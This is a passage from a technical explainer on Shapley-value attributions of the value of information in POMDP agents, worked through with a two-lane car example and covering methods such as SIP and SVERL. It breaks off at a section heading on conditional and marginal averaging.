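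This assumes that the car knows which kind of trip it is on. If it does not, its probability that both lanes are clear is 0.65, the average of 0.4 and 0.9, and it goes, with an expected reward of 3. Learning about both lanes would raise this to 6.5, a gain of 3.5 rather than 2.5. The gain is larger by 1 because the car starts from an expected reward of 3, whereas if it knew the kind of trip it would start from 0 or 8, which average 4. Mixing two beliefs into one therefore creates a new game, whose shares are generally not the averages of the shares in the original two games.

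Linearity also lets a developer break down a share at a single belief by true state, because the value of information is an average over the possible true states. In each state, the agent would learn the features' true values and revise its expected reward. The table shows how much the car's expected reward changes in each state of the two lanes, leaving out Z.

| True state | Probability | Hears X | Hears Y | Hears both | Share of X | Share of Y |
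|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Only X clear | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Y clear | 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Both blocked | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

When only Y is clear, X has a negative share. Hearing about Y alone makes the car expect 6, and hearing that X is blocked brings this back to 0. But the news about X also prevents a collision, so a negative share in one state doesn't mean that the information was harmful. The shares become non-negative only when averaged over the states.

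### Adding rewards does not add the games

The value of information is not additive across the parts of a reward, so we cannot use linearity to separate how much a feature matters for safety from how much it matters for speed. Suppose we split the car's reward into a progress part, which is +10 for going when both lanes are clear, and a safety part, which is −10 for going when either lane is blocked.

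If the reward were only the progress part, going would never be worse than waiting, so the car would always go and information would be worth nothing. If the reward were only the safety part, the car would always wait, and information would again be worth nothing. Both games are therefore zero for every set of features, but the game for the combined reward has a total of 4.

The two separate cars can choose different actions, while the real car has to choose one action that serves both purposes. Mathematically, the maximum of a sum is not generally the sum of the maxima. This doesn't violate the axiom, which is about adding characteristic functions, not rewards.

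A developer can still split the credit by holding the car's behaviour fixed. For each set of features, the developer finds the best policy for the combined reward, then measures how much of the gain comes from each part of the reward. A car that observes only Y goes whenever Y is clear, which gains 10 × 0.4 = 4 in progress and loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 in safety. A car that observes both lanes gains 4 in progress and loses nothing in safety. A car that observes neither lane, or only X, waits, so both parts are 0.

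| Part of the reward | Knows X | Knows Y | Knows both | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Combined | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Here the games add, and so do the features' shares. All the credit for X comes from safety, while knowing about Y brings progress but also adds some risk.

For agents with a fixed policy, Beechey and colleagues interpret linearity in terms of mixing policies. If an agent follows one policy with probability α at each step and another policy otherwise, a feature's contribution to the probability of an action should be the same mixture of its contributions under the two policies. This interpretation fits their characteristic function only in some cases. They calculate what an agent would do without a feature by averaging over the states it tends to visit under its policy, and an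 agent that mixes two policies may visit states in different proportions than it would under either policy alone. The game for the mixed policy is then not the mixture of the two original games, although the Shapley value is still linear.

### The case against linearity

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that linearity has no clear motivation in explanation. They focus on its additive part, which concerns the sum of two games. They argue that such a sum is not especially meaningful, so there is little reason to choose a rule because it handles sums well. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

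In the two-lane example, the division into 0.5 and 3.5 depends on this axiom. Efficiency and the null-player axiom require only that X and Y share 4 and that Z gets nothing, and symmetry does not apply. The exact split comes from comparing the car's decision with two simpler games that the car never plays. Someone who sees no reason to make that comparison could accept the other axioms and give each lane 2.

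Averaging over situations provides a reason. Suppose a car spends half its trips at a junction where knowing about Y is worth 6 and X is irrelevant, and the other half at a junction where knowing about both lanes is worth 2 and knowing about only one is worth nothing. The average values are 0 for X, 3 for Y and 4 for both, as in the two-lane example. Splitting the total equally among non-null features gives X and Y shares of 0 and 6 at the first junction and 1 and 1 at the second, for averages of 0.5 and 3.5. Applying the same rule directly to the average values gives 2 and 2. A developer who used this rule would therefore get different shares depending on whether they averaged before or after splitting.

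Requiring the two answers to agree implies the full linearity axiom. Mixing any game with a game that is zero everywhere shows that the shares must scale with the game, and a sum of two games is twice their average, so the shares must also add. Anyone who wants averages of shares to be meaningful therefore has to accept linearity. This argument is weaker for a developer who looks at one belief at a time and never averages. Young's theorem gives that developer a better defence of the Shapley value, because it relies on marginality rather than an axiom about sums.

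Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary when a model adds up the effects of its features. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Splitting credit equally among the non-null features would ignore the sizes of the coefficients.

Their main example against the Shapley value is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, the expected product is zero whenever any of them is unknown. All the features then get the same share of the prediction, whatever their values. For instance, if the model multiplies 1 by 100, each feature gets 50.

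Dropping linearity would not change this result. Only the full set of features has a non-zero value, so the features are interchangeable, and efficiency and symmetry alone require an equal split. The example is better understood as an objection to symmetry or to the choice of characteristic function. The same objection applies to the joint gain of 1 in the two-lane example. Lane X is clear with probability 0.8 and lane Y with probability 0.5, but each gets half of the gain because neither produces any of it alone.

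### Null players and the two "null" properties

Mahmud and colleagues list two properties of the value of information. Revealing features for zero steps is worth nothing (Null 1), and so is revealing an empty set of features for any number of steps (Null 2). Neither is the null-player axiom, because both describe the characteristic function and hold whatever rule we use to divide the total. An equal split among all features, for example, is compatible with both but still gives Z a third of the credit.

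Their method gives null players zero because it uses Shapley's formula, but they do not list this property. They do list efficiency, and they name it as one of the main reasons for choosing the Shapley value over other attribution methods. Efficiency alone is a weak reason, since the equal splits and the fixed order are efficient too. The stronger reason is the combination of efficiency with the other axioms.

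### Finding null features from a diagram

To confirm that one of n features is a null player, we have to check its contribution to all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other features. Sometimes a diagram of the problem makes this unnecessary. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) study diagrams with nodes for facts, decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision means the agent knows the fact when it decides, and the other arrows show what influences what.

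The criterion is whether a fact could give the agent any information about the rewards its decision can affect, given the decision itself and everything else the agent knows when it decides. The test is d-separation, which checks whether every path between the fact and those rewards is blocked. A known variable blocks a path unless two arrows on the path point into it. If two arrows do point into a variable, it blocks the path only when neither it nor anything it influences is known.

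In the two-lane example, arrows run from X, Y and Z to the decision, and from X, Y and the decision to the reward. The arrow from X to the reward is a direct path that nothing blocks, so X might be useful. One path from Z runs through the decision to the reward, and the decision blocks it. The other paths from Z run through the decision back to X or Y, then to the reward. Two arrows meet at the decision on these paths, so the decision doesn't block them, but X and Y do, because the car knows them. We can therefore delete the arrow from Z to the decision.

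In problems with several decisions, deleting one useless arrow can make another useless, so the procedure repeats until no useless arrows remain. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that a fact whose arrow is deleted has zero value of information, whatever the probabilities and rewards. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for facts about the environment. If the arrow remains, at least one choice of probabilities and rewards makes the fact valuable. Their proof covers soluble diagrams, in which the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier.

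The criterion covers every possible set of numbers, so a surviving arrow guarantees only that the fact is valuable for some of them, which may not include the numbers in the problem at hand. For example, if the car can learn only about X, the arrow from X survives, but this information is worth nothing with the original numbers. Reducing the penalty from 10 to 5 is enough to make it valuable.

A deleted arrow does not always identify a null player either, because the criterion takes the agent's other information as given. Suppose Z is a second sensor that reports the state of lane Y exactly. The criterion deletes the arrow from Z if the car knows Y, since Z then adds nothing, but learning Z is worth 3 if the car does not know Y. Z is certain to be a null player only if the criterion deletes its arrow whatever other features the car knows, as it does when Z is the colour of a parked car.

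X, by contrast, is worth nothing alone but valuable alongside another feature. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove their result with a construction whose simplest form is equivalent to guessing whether two coin flips differ. Each flip would appear worthless if tested alone, but neither is a null player. If a correct guess earns 1, the Shapley value gives each flip 0.25.

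## Information that lasts for several steps

In every calculation so far, the agent receives its information once, just before a single decision. A moving car makes one decision after another, and what it learns about the traffic soon goes out of date. The value of seeing a lane can therefore depend on how long the car will be able to see it.

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with a car at an intersection that has an efficient route straight ahead and a less efficient one to the right. The car's sensors need time to detect traffic in two lanes, and its estimates improve with each step it waits but get worse each time it moves. The car therefore waits and then turns right. It never goes straight, because it would lose track of the traffic partway across, where stopping to look again is risky. If the car could see both lanes for one step, it would wait less but still turn right. If it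 could see them for several steps, it would sometimes go straight, since it could move into the intersection and still escape to the right if a lane was blocked.

### How SIP works

Sequential Information Probing (SIP), the method of Mahmud and colleagues, measures the effect of such information by comparing two models. One is the original POMDP. The other, which they call the mirror, has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, but there the agent also sees the true values of a chosen set of features C. The procedure has five steps:

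1. Take the agent's current belief b and compute V\*(b), its best expected return in the original POMDP.
2. Choose a set of features C and place the agent in the mirror for that set, with the same belief.
3. Let the agent act in the mirror for some number of steps, then return it to the original POMDP with whatever belief it has by then.
4. Compute the expected return of the whole run, including the part after the return, and subtract V\*(b). The difference is the value of information v(C).
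5. Repeat this for every set of features, and apply Shapley's formula to the results.

Suppose the agent stays in the mirror for exactly K steps. At each of them it hears the values c of the features in C and updates its belief to β. Averaged over the agent's belief about the true state, Mahmud and colleagues' recursion for the expected return is

V(b, C, K) = Σ Pr(c) × maxₐ [ R(β, a) + γ Σ Pr(b′ | β, a) V(b′, C, K − 1) ]

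The outer sum runs over the values the agent might hear, and the inner sum over the beliefs that may follow its action. The recursion ends with V(b, C, 0) = V\*(b), because the agent is then back in the original POMDP. The value of information is v(C) = V(b, C, K) − V\*(b). If K is 1 and the run ends after one decision, this is the formula from the two-lane example.

Mahmud and colleagues find the best policy for such a run by combining the two worlds into a single POMDP. They add a counter to the state for the number of steps left in the mirror, and the agent observes the true values of C while the counter is above zero. The counter only goes down, so the agent can't re-enter the mirror. A policy for the combined model takes the remaining time into account. For example, when the counter is at one, the agent may avoid an action that is safe only if it can observe C for three more steps.

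Duration can matter even when the agent already knows the present value of a feature. Suppose the car is certain the light is red, and its run ends after the next step, without discounting. The light turns green by then with probability 0.1. A single green report from the camera is not enough to make the car go, so without further information it earns 0. Seeing the true colour for one step adds nothing, because the car already knows the light is red. If it sees the colour for two steps, it crosses whenever the light has changed and earns 0.1 on average.

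### Three ways of ending the information

SIP has three modes, which differ in how long the agent stays in the mirror and whether it plans for the information it will get there.

In the first mode, KS, the agent stays for exactly K steps and follows the best policy for that situation. The recursion above uses this mode.

In the second, GE, the duration is random. After each step the agent stays in the mirror with probability λ and otherwise returns to the original POMDP. The number of steps follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − λ), which is about 6.7 for λ = 0.85. The agent again follows the best policy for its situation, but it doesn't know how long it will stay in the mirror. In the recursion, λ V(b′, C) + (1 − λ) V\*(b′) replaces V(b′, C, K − 1), where V(b′, C) is the expected return of an agent still in the mirror.

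In the third, MY (for "myopic"), the agent stays for K steps but keeps the policy it had in the original POMDP. It updates its belief with everything it sees, but picks each action as if it would see nothing more. The recursion uses the original policy's action for β in place of the maximum. A developer can estimate this value by simulating the existing policy, without solving a new model for each set of features.

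KS and MY agree when K = 1. Under KS, an agent that has used up its only visible step faces the original problem with a better belief, and the original policy gives the best action for that belief. The modes differ only when more information is still to come, because the KS agent plans for it and the MY agent doesn't.

### A two-step example

A car can take a detour, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the run, or enter a junction, which gives no immediate reward. At the second step, inside the junction, it can turn off for a reward of 2 or go straight on for a reward of +10 if a lane is clear and −10 if it is blocked. The lane is clear half the time, and its state at the second step is independent of its state at the first. Rewards are not discounted.

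Without information, going straight on has an expected reward of 0, so a car in the junction would turn off for a reward of 2. The detour is better, and V\* = 4.

Now suppose the car can see the lane at both steps and plans for this, as under KS with K = 2. If it enters, half the time it will go straight on and get 10, and half the time it will turn off and get 2, so it averages 6. This is better than the 4 it gets from the detour, so the information is worth 6 − 4 = 2.

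Under MY, the information is worth nothing. The car still believes that entering leads to a payment of 2, so it takes the detour and never reaches the point where seeing the lane would have helped.

Under GE, a car that enters will still see the lane at the second step with probability λ. Entering is then worth 6λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + 4λ, and the value of information is the larger of 0 and 4λ − 2, which stays at zero until λ passes 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the information is worth 0 even though the geometric distribution gives an average of two visible steps. Two guaranteed steps are worth 2. Similarly, the car at Mahmud and colleagues' intersection won't make two forward moves in a row unless it is guaranteed to see the traffic for at least two steps.

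If the car sees the lane only at the first step, the value is 0 in every mode, because the lane's state at that step is unrelated to its later state. The entire value of 2 under KS comes from what the car will see at the second step, although this affects the choice the car makes now. SIP does not separate the contributions of the two steps, because it treats each feature as one player for the whole period. The Shapley values therefore show which features matter but not at which step.

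### How a share can become negative

The detour's reward is now 1 or 2.5 with equal chance, depending on a feature W, and the junction is the same as before. The detour's average reward is 1.75, so an uninformed car enters and turns off for a reward of 2, and V\* = 2. The table gives the values and shares for the three modes, with the features visible for both steps under KS and MY.

| Mode | W alone | Lane alone | Both | Share of W | Share of lane |
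|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, K = 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 3.875 |
| GE, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| MY, K = 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 3 |

A car that sees only W takes the detour when the detour's reward is 2.5 and enters when that reward is 1, so the car earns 2.25 on average, a gain of 0.25. A car that sees only the lane enters in every mode, and under KS and MY it earns 6, a gain of 4.

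The modes differ when the car sees both. Under KS, it knows that entering is worth 6 and ignores the detour whatever W is, so W adds no value once the car sees the lane. Under MY, it thinks that entering is worth 2. When it learns from W that the detour is worth 2.5, it takes the detour and gives up the 6 from entering, a loss of 3.5. This happens half the time, so the average loss is 1.75 and the gain falls from 4 to 2.25. W therefore contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −1.75 if it is added second, for an average of −0.75.

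The proof that more information never lowers the total relies on the agent being able to ignore a new fact whenever that is better. The MY car can ignore W, but it has no reason to, because it doesn't know that it is about to see the lane. Under KS and GE the agent plans with the right expectations, so the proof still holds and no share can be negative.

If the original policy is optimal, MY still does at least as well as no information for any single set of features. At its last visible step, the agent faces the original problem with a better belief. Because V\* is convex, its average over the beliefs the agent might then hold is at least V\*(b). At earlier steps, the agent picks the best action for a future without further information, and the future it gets is at least as good. Each of the three totals under MY is therefore positive, even though one of the shares is negative.

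The negative share is a valid warning to an engineer who plans to add sensors without recomputing the policy. Installing the lane sensor alone would gain 4, while installing both would gain only 2.25. But the MY figures give W the wrong sign if they are used as a quick estimate of what information is worth to an agent that can replan.

### The stated properties, and an error in the upper bound

Mahmud and colleagues list three properties of the value of information besides efficiency and the zero value of an empty set. These three properties concern its duration, the modes and its size.

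Null 1 is the property that information lasting for no steps has zero value. They write this as K = 0 for KS and λ = 0 for GE. This is right for KS, but for GE it conflicts with their recursion, in which the agent starts in the mirror and sees the features once before it can leave. With λ = 0 the agent gets exactly one visible step, which is worth 4 in the two-lane example. The property would hold for GE if the agent could also leave the mirror before its first step.

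The value under MY is never greater than under KS, because both agents receive the same information for the same number of steps and the KS agent makes the best possible use of it. In the two-step examples, the value is 0 under MY against 2 under KS, and 2.25 against 4 when both features are visible.

The last property sets limits:

0 ≤ v(C) ≤ QMDP(b) − V\*(b)

QMDP is a standard way to overestimate the value of a POMDP. It assumes that the agent chooses its current action based on its current belief and sees the full state from the next step on. For each action, it calculates the average return, weighted by the belief, from taking that action now and seeing the full state when acting afterward. It then keeps the highest average.

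The two-lane example has no next step. QMDP assigns an average value of −2 to going and 0 to waiting, so QMDP(b) = 0. V\*(b) is also 0, so the upper limit is 0, but the value of information is 4. The upper limit is 0 in every problem with a single decision, because QMDP and V\* are equal there.

The paper might have meant something else by QMDP, but the definition it cites is the usual one. It refers to Hauskrecht's *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a survey from 2000 that defines two overestimates side by side. The MDP approximation is

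M(b) = Σ b(s) V\_MDP(s)

where V\_MDP(s) is the best expected return from state s for an agent that always sees the full state. QMDP is

QMDP(b) = maxₐ Σ b(s) Q\_MDP(s, a)

where Q\_MDP(s, a) is the return from taking action a in s and acting with full sight afterwards. In the first formula the agent can choose a separate action for each state, while in the second it must choose one action for all of them. Hauskrecht proves that V\*(b) ≤ QMDP(b) ≤ M(b). A recent paper, *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), also describes QMDP as the assumption that agents can fully observe their state in the future.

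In an example from the same paper, the gain from information exceeds the limit even though the agent has more than one step. The agent can guess immediately, with a 50% chance of being right, or first take an action that provides no information. The true value is 0.5. QMDP assumes that the state becomes visible after the first action, so it assigns a value of γ to waiting one step and then guessing correctly. Revealing the state before the first guess would raise the return from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5, but the limit would be only γ − 0.5, or 0.4 at γ = 0.9.

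The correct limit uses M in place of QMDP:

0 ≤ v(C) ≤ M(b) − V\*(b)

An agent that sees every feature at every step can do whatever an agent in the mirror can do, so its average return is at least as high. In the two-lane example, M(b) = 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the limit equals the value of learning about both lanes. QMDP would be a valid limit for a version of SIP in which the features became visible only after the agent's first action.

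### Putting the values on a scale from 0 to 1

Mahmud and colleagues use the limits to normalise their scores, so that developers can compare sets of features within one POMDP and across several. With the corrected limit, the normalised share of feature i is

φᵢ(v) ÷ (M(b) − V\*(b))

Under KS and GE, the shares are never negative and add up to at most M(b) − V\*(b), so each normalised share lies between 0 and 1. The normalised shares add up to 1 only if the agent sees all the features for as long as they matter. With the QMDP limit, normalising the shares in the two-lane example would require dividing by zero.

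The scale does not suit MY. In the example with W, M(b) = 6 and V\*(b) = 2, so the normalised shares under MY are −0.19 for W and 0.75 for the lane. The limits apply to the value of a whole set, so an individual share can be negative.

Normalising also removes the scale of the rewards, so the normalised shares stay the same if the designers multiply every reward by a hundred. The divisor also depends on the belief, so equal scores at two moments can represent very different gains. The table shows this for the two-lane example, where lane X is still clear with probability 0.8 and the probability that lane Y is clear varies.

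| Probability that Y is clear | Value of both | Share of X | Share of Y | Normalised X | Normalised Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows have identical normalised shares, although the information is worth two and a half times as much in the second. A developer can use the raw values to see when the car most needs information, and the normalised ones to see what kind it needs.

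### How the value changes with the belief

The table also shows the ranking of the lanes reversing. When Y is clear with probability 0.9, the uninformed car goes, and most of its risk comes from X. An attribution computed at one belief is therefore a poor guide to the attribution at another, so a developer has to recompute it as the agent's belief changes.

Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) make practical use of this variation in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, but they define the value of information differently. At a given belief, it is the best expected return of an agent that uses its ordinary observations, minus that of an agent that plans a sequence of actions and ignores its observations. This measures what the agent's existing sensors are worth, whereas SIP measures what the agent would gain by seeing more. A car that already sees everything has a SIP value of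 zero, but it might drive very badly if it ignored its observations. If SIP reveals all the features for the whole run, the two quantities add up to the difference in best expected return between an agent that observes nothing and one that sees everything.

Planning in a POMDP is slow because the number of possible histories multiplies with every observation the agent might receive. The method of Laouar and colleagues ignores observations at beliefs where they matter little. At each belief it compares the return from using the next observation with the return from ignoring it, and ignores it if the loss is at most a fraction κ of the former. They prove that the resulting error over d steps is at most

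κ × R\_max/(1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

where R\_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The guarantee is loose. With κ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −10 and 10, it allows an error of up to 50 over a long run, when the highest possible return is 100.

The method did much better in simulations than this worst case might suggest. Laouar and colleagues tested it on tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and a game of laser tag with about 1.5 million possible observations. It earned the highest average return on all three. On the rock task, even a planner that ignored every observation beat a standard one. These planners had only 100 to 1,000 simulated runs to choose an action, so the results show that ignoring some observations saves planning time, not that those observations would be worthless to an agent with unlimited time.

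The planner that did worst on all three tasks gave extra credit to actions with unpredictable observations, as a rough guide to where it could gain information. Laouar and colleagues suggest that it may have pursued observations unrelated to the reward. Howard made a similar complaint about Shannon's measure sixty years earlier.

### Agents that are better off not knowing

An agent that follows its own best policy never loses by learning more, but some agents have to follow rules set by others. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) studies the owners of structures such as bridges, who must make repairs when the probability of damage passes a legal limit. The owners have to share everything they learn with the regulator, so they can't ignore bad news.

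A one-decision version shows the effect. Suppose unrepaired damage costs the owner 1 and a repair costs 0.6. Without the law, the owner would repair only if the probability of damage were above 60%, but the law requires a repair once it reaches 35%. The probability is now 30%, so the owner does nothing and expects to lose 0.3. A free inspection would move the probability to 20% or 40% with equal chance. The owner would expect to lose 0.2 at 20% and would have to pay 0.6 for a repair at 40%, for an average loss of 0.4. The inspection therefore has a value of −0.1, and the owner would pay up to 0.1 to avoid it.

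Just above the limit, the rule makes information more valuable. At a probability of 40%, the owner must repair the structure, at a cost of 0.6. Suppose an inspection would move the probability to 30% or 50% with equal chance. The owner could then avoid the repair half the time, which lowers the expected cost to 0.45, so the inspection is worth 0.15. Without the rule, the owner would leave the structure alone in either case, and the inspection would be worth nothing.

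In both cases the expected cost jumps at the legal limit. The argument that information can't hurt depends on the return being convex in the belief, and such a jump breaks the convexity. Li and Pozzi show that wherever convexity fails, at least one source of information has a negative value.

In another, long-running example, a component deteriorates from intact to damaged with probability 0.04 per step, and from damaged to failed with probability 0.12. A repair costs the owner half as much as a failure, but the regulator counts it as only a quarter as much. The regulator's best policy is to repair above a 35% probability of damage, while the owner would wait until about 60%. A noisy sensor then has a negative value to the owner at every probability below 35%. The loss is greatest just below 35%, where a single reading with none to follow costs the owner about 8% of the cost of a failure.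 A permanent stream of readings costs the owner 16% on average.

The harm shrinks if the regulator adjusts the limit to the information available. The regulator's own best limit rises to 44% with the noisy sensor and to 52% with a more precise one, which is closer to what the owner would choose.

A driving system with a fixed rule to brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian passes a threshold could be in the same position as the owner. Shapley's formula would still divide the total among the features, but the total could be a loss, and the scale from 0 to 1 would no longer apply. A developer would see this only if the model included the rule. If KS allowed any policy, it would describe a car that could break the rule, and more information would never make that car worse off.

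## Missing information and used information

SIP measures what an agent would gain by seeing features it lacks. To measure how much an agent depends on features it already sees, we have to hide them. Beechey and colleagues do this in SVERL's outcome game and measure how the agent's expected return changes.

The value of information cannot measure this dependence. A feature that the agent already knows and will continue to know has a share of zero, even if the agent's action depends entirely on it, as the car's stop depended on the red light.

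Mahmud and colleagues suggest that developers can debug a car by looking for features that should have mattered but that the value of information did not highlight. This works for features the car sees badly, but developers need another measure to tell whether the car is using a feature it sees well.

### SVERL's outcome game

SVERL takes an agent that sees the whole state and has a fixed policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The policy doesn't specify what the agent does when it sees only the features in a set C, so SVERL has to supply a rule. It averages the policy over the states that are compatible with what the agent still sees:

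π\_C(a | s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s\_C) π(a | s′)

Here s\_C denotes the values of the features in C in state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that share those values. It weights each state by how often the agent visits it when following π. For example, if the agent turns left on three quarters of its visits to the compatible states, it now turns left with probability 0.75.

In the local version of the game, v(C) is the expected return from s when the agent uses π\_C every time it is in s and its ordinary policy everywhere else. An agent that sees nothing in s still acts and receives reward, so v(∅) is usually not zero. The Shapley values therefore divide v(F) − v(∅), the difference in expected return between seeing every feature in s and seeing none.

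Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. The second sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right there takes the vehicle off the map and ends the run. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination adds 10. At the second sign, the return is 9 for turning left, −1 for turning right, and 4 on average for choosing at random.

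In one example, two agents drive identically when they see the whole sign. Agent A follows the direction and turns at random if the direction is hidden. Agent B can work out the right turn from either the direction or the distance. The table gives their returns and shares at the second sign.

| What the agent sees | Return, agent A | Return, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 9 | 9 |
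| Direction only | 9 | 9 |
| Distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| **Share of direction** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Share of distance** | 0 | 2.5 |

At the first sign, both features get zero for both agents, because either turn leads to a return of 8. The direction still determines which way the vehicle turns, and it gets credit for that in SVERL's separate behaviour game, which divides the probability of an action.

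A and B drive identically when they see the full signs. Their shares differ only because they would act differently with part of the sign missing. SVERL's averaging rule produces agent B. The vehicle meets only two signs, and "2 miles" appears on only one of them, so the distance alone identifies the state.

Hiding features in only one state can miss their importance in other states, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* also defines a global version, in which the agent uses π\_C in every state. The shares are averages over the states the agent visits. The paper's example is a driving system for which seeing a pedestrian matters a lot in a few states and seeing road markings matters a little in many.

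Suppose a car crosses two similar junctions in a row and always knows which one it has reached. The traffic at the second is independent of the traffic at the first. The local game for the first junction hides the lanes only there, so the second junction adds the same amount to every v(C) and doesn't affect the shares. The global game hides the lanes at both junctions, which on average doubles each lane's share.

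Neither version credits a feature merely because it affects the return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, note that the method measures only how useful features are as information for decisions, so a feature central to how the environment works can get zero. For instance, a headwind might slow a car by the same amount whatever the car does. The wind would lower the car's return, but hiding the wind speed from the car would change nothing. The value of information would be zero for the same reason.

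### The two-lane car with a fixed policy

In the two-lane example, the re-optimised agent chose the best action for whatever it knew. Suppose instead that the car sees both lanes and has a fixed policy of going only if both are clear. The average return for each set of features, over the four possible states of the lanes, then works out as follows:

- If the car sees neither lane, it goes with probability 0.4, because that is how often it goes when it can see. Going blindly has an expected reward of −2, so the average return is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8.
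- If it sees only X, it waits when X is blocked and goes half the time when X is clear. Going then has an expected reward of 0, so the average return is 0.
- If it sees only Y, it waits when Y is blocked and goes with probability 0.8 when Y is clear. Going then has an expected reward of 6, so the average return is 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.4.
- If it sees both lanes, it follows its ordinary policy and the average return is 4.

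| Agent | Sees neither | Sees X | Sees Y | Sees both | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-optimised | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed policy | −0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The two agents earn the same when they see both lanes, but the fixed policy has a higher value of information, 4.8 rather than 4, because it does worse when it sees neither. In that case the re-optimised car waits, while the fixed policy still goes four times in ten. Most of the extra 0.8 goes to X, because seeing X alone keeps the fixed policy from going when X is blocked but has no value to the re-optimised car, which would have waited anyway.

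Beechey and colleagues prove that π\_C imitates the original policy as closely as the features in C allow, measured by the mean squared difference in action probabilities. The blind car therefore sometimes goes, because going with probability 0.4 gives an error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, while always waiting gives 0.4. The rule preserves how often the car goes, even though this lowers its return.

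For this reason, the proof that more information never lowers the total doesn't apply here. Suppose a car sees two features: whether crossing is safe, and whether the road is quiet or busy. Quiet and busy roads are equally likely. Crossing is safe nine times in ten on a quiet road and one time in ten on a busy road. A safe crossing gives a reward of 1 on either road, while an unsafe crossing gives −100 on a quiet road and −1 on a busy road. The car follows the optimal policy, which is to cross exactly when crossing is safe.

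If we hide both features, the car crosses half the time, for an average return of about −2.5. If it sees only the kind of road, it crosses nine times in ten on quiet roads, where a mistake is disastrous, and its average return falls to about −4.1. Once the car sees whether crossing is safe, the kind of road makes no difference. The share for the kind of road is the average of these two effects, about −0.8. For a re-optimised agent, the share would be zero, because a car that knew only the kind of road would always wait.

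For two versions of the two-lane car, the two attributions give opposite answers:

| Car | Value of information, X and Y | Used information, X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither lane and always waits | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Sees both lanes and goes only if both are clear | 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 3.6 |

An engineer needs the value of information to decide which sensor to install in the first car, and the shares for the second car's fixed policy to find out what that car's performance depends on.

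Using both sets of shares can expose a fault that neither would reveal alone. Suppose a car sees both lanes but goes whenever Y is clear and ignores X. Its average return is 3, against −1 if we hide both lanes. Hiding or showing X never changes its behaviour, so X gets 0 and Y gets 4. When we divide the value of information for a car that sees neither lane, X gets 0.5, so X is useful and the first car's policy doesn't use it. The first shares alone can't distinguish this fault from a case where X is irrelevant to crossing safely.

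### Other ways to hide a feature

Besides averaging, one could decide what an agent would do without a feature by retraining the agent for every set of features. Beechey and colleagues reject retraining because it may fail when the agent sees only part of the state. They also point out that the original policy may have been poor, or may not have come from training on rewards, in which case a retrained policy would be little evidence of how the original agent would behave.

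The second objection is decisive if we want to explain the existing policy. After retraining, the car that ignores X would use it, and the shares would no longer describe the car that the engineer has. But successful retraining produces a re-optimised agent, which is what we need to measure the value of missing information.

A method that needs less computation replaces each hidden feature with a fixed placeholder. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent has no reason to treat a placeholder as a sign of missing information unless it was trained to. In the two-lane example, the shares depend on how the car's policy treats the placeholder. If the policy treats it as "blocked", the car waits unless it sees both lanes, the returns are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and each lane's share is 2. If the policy treats it as "clear", a car that sees neither lane always goes, the returns are −2, 0, 3 and 4, and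 the shares are 1.5 for X and 4.5 for Y.

Placeholders are still the right choice when an engineer wants to know what will happen if a sensor fails, and a failed sensor always reports "blocked". The placeholder is then the input the car would actually receive. The averaged policy would instead describe a car that guesses at the missing lane in proportion to past experience.

Training the agent with some features masked can also teach it what a placeholder means. According to Beechey and colleagues, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in 2022 but limited how many features they masked at once, to keep training stable. But the Shapley formula needs every set of features, including the small ones, and a feature's importance may appear only when most of the others are missing.

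### Conditional and marginal averaging

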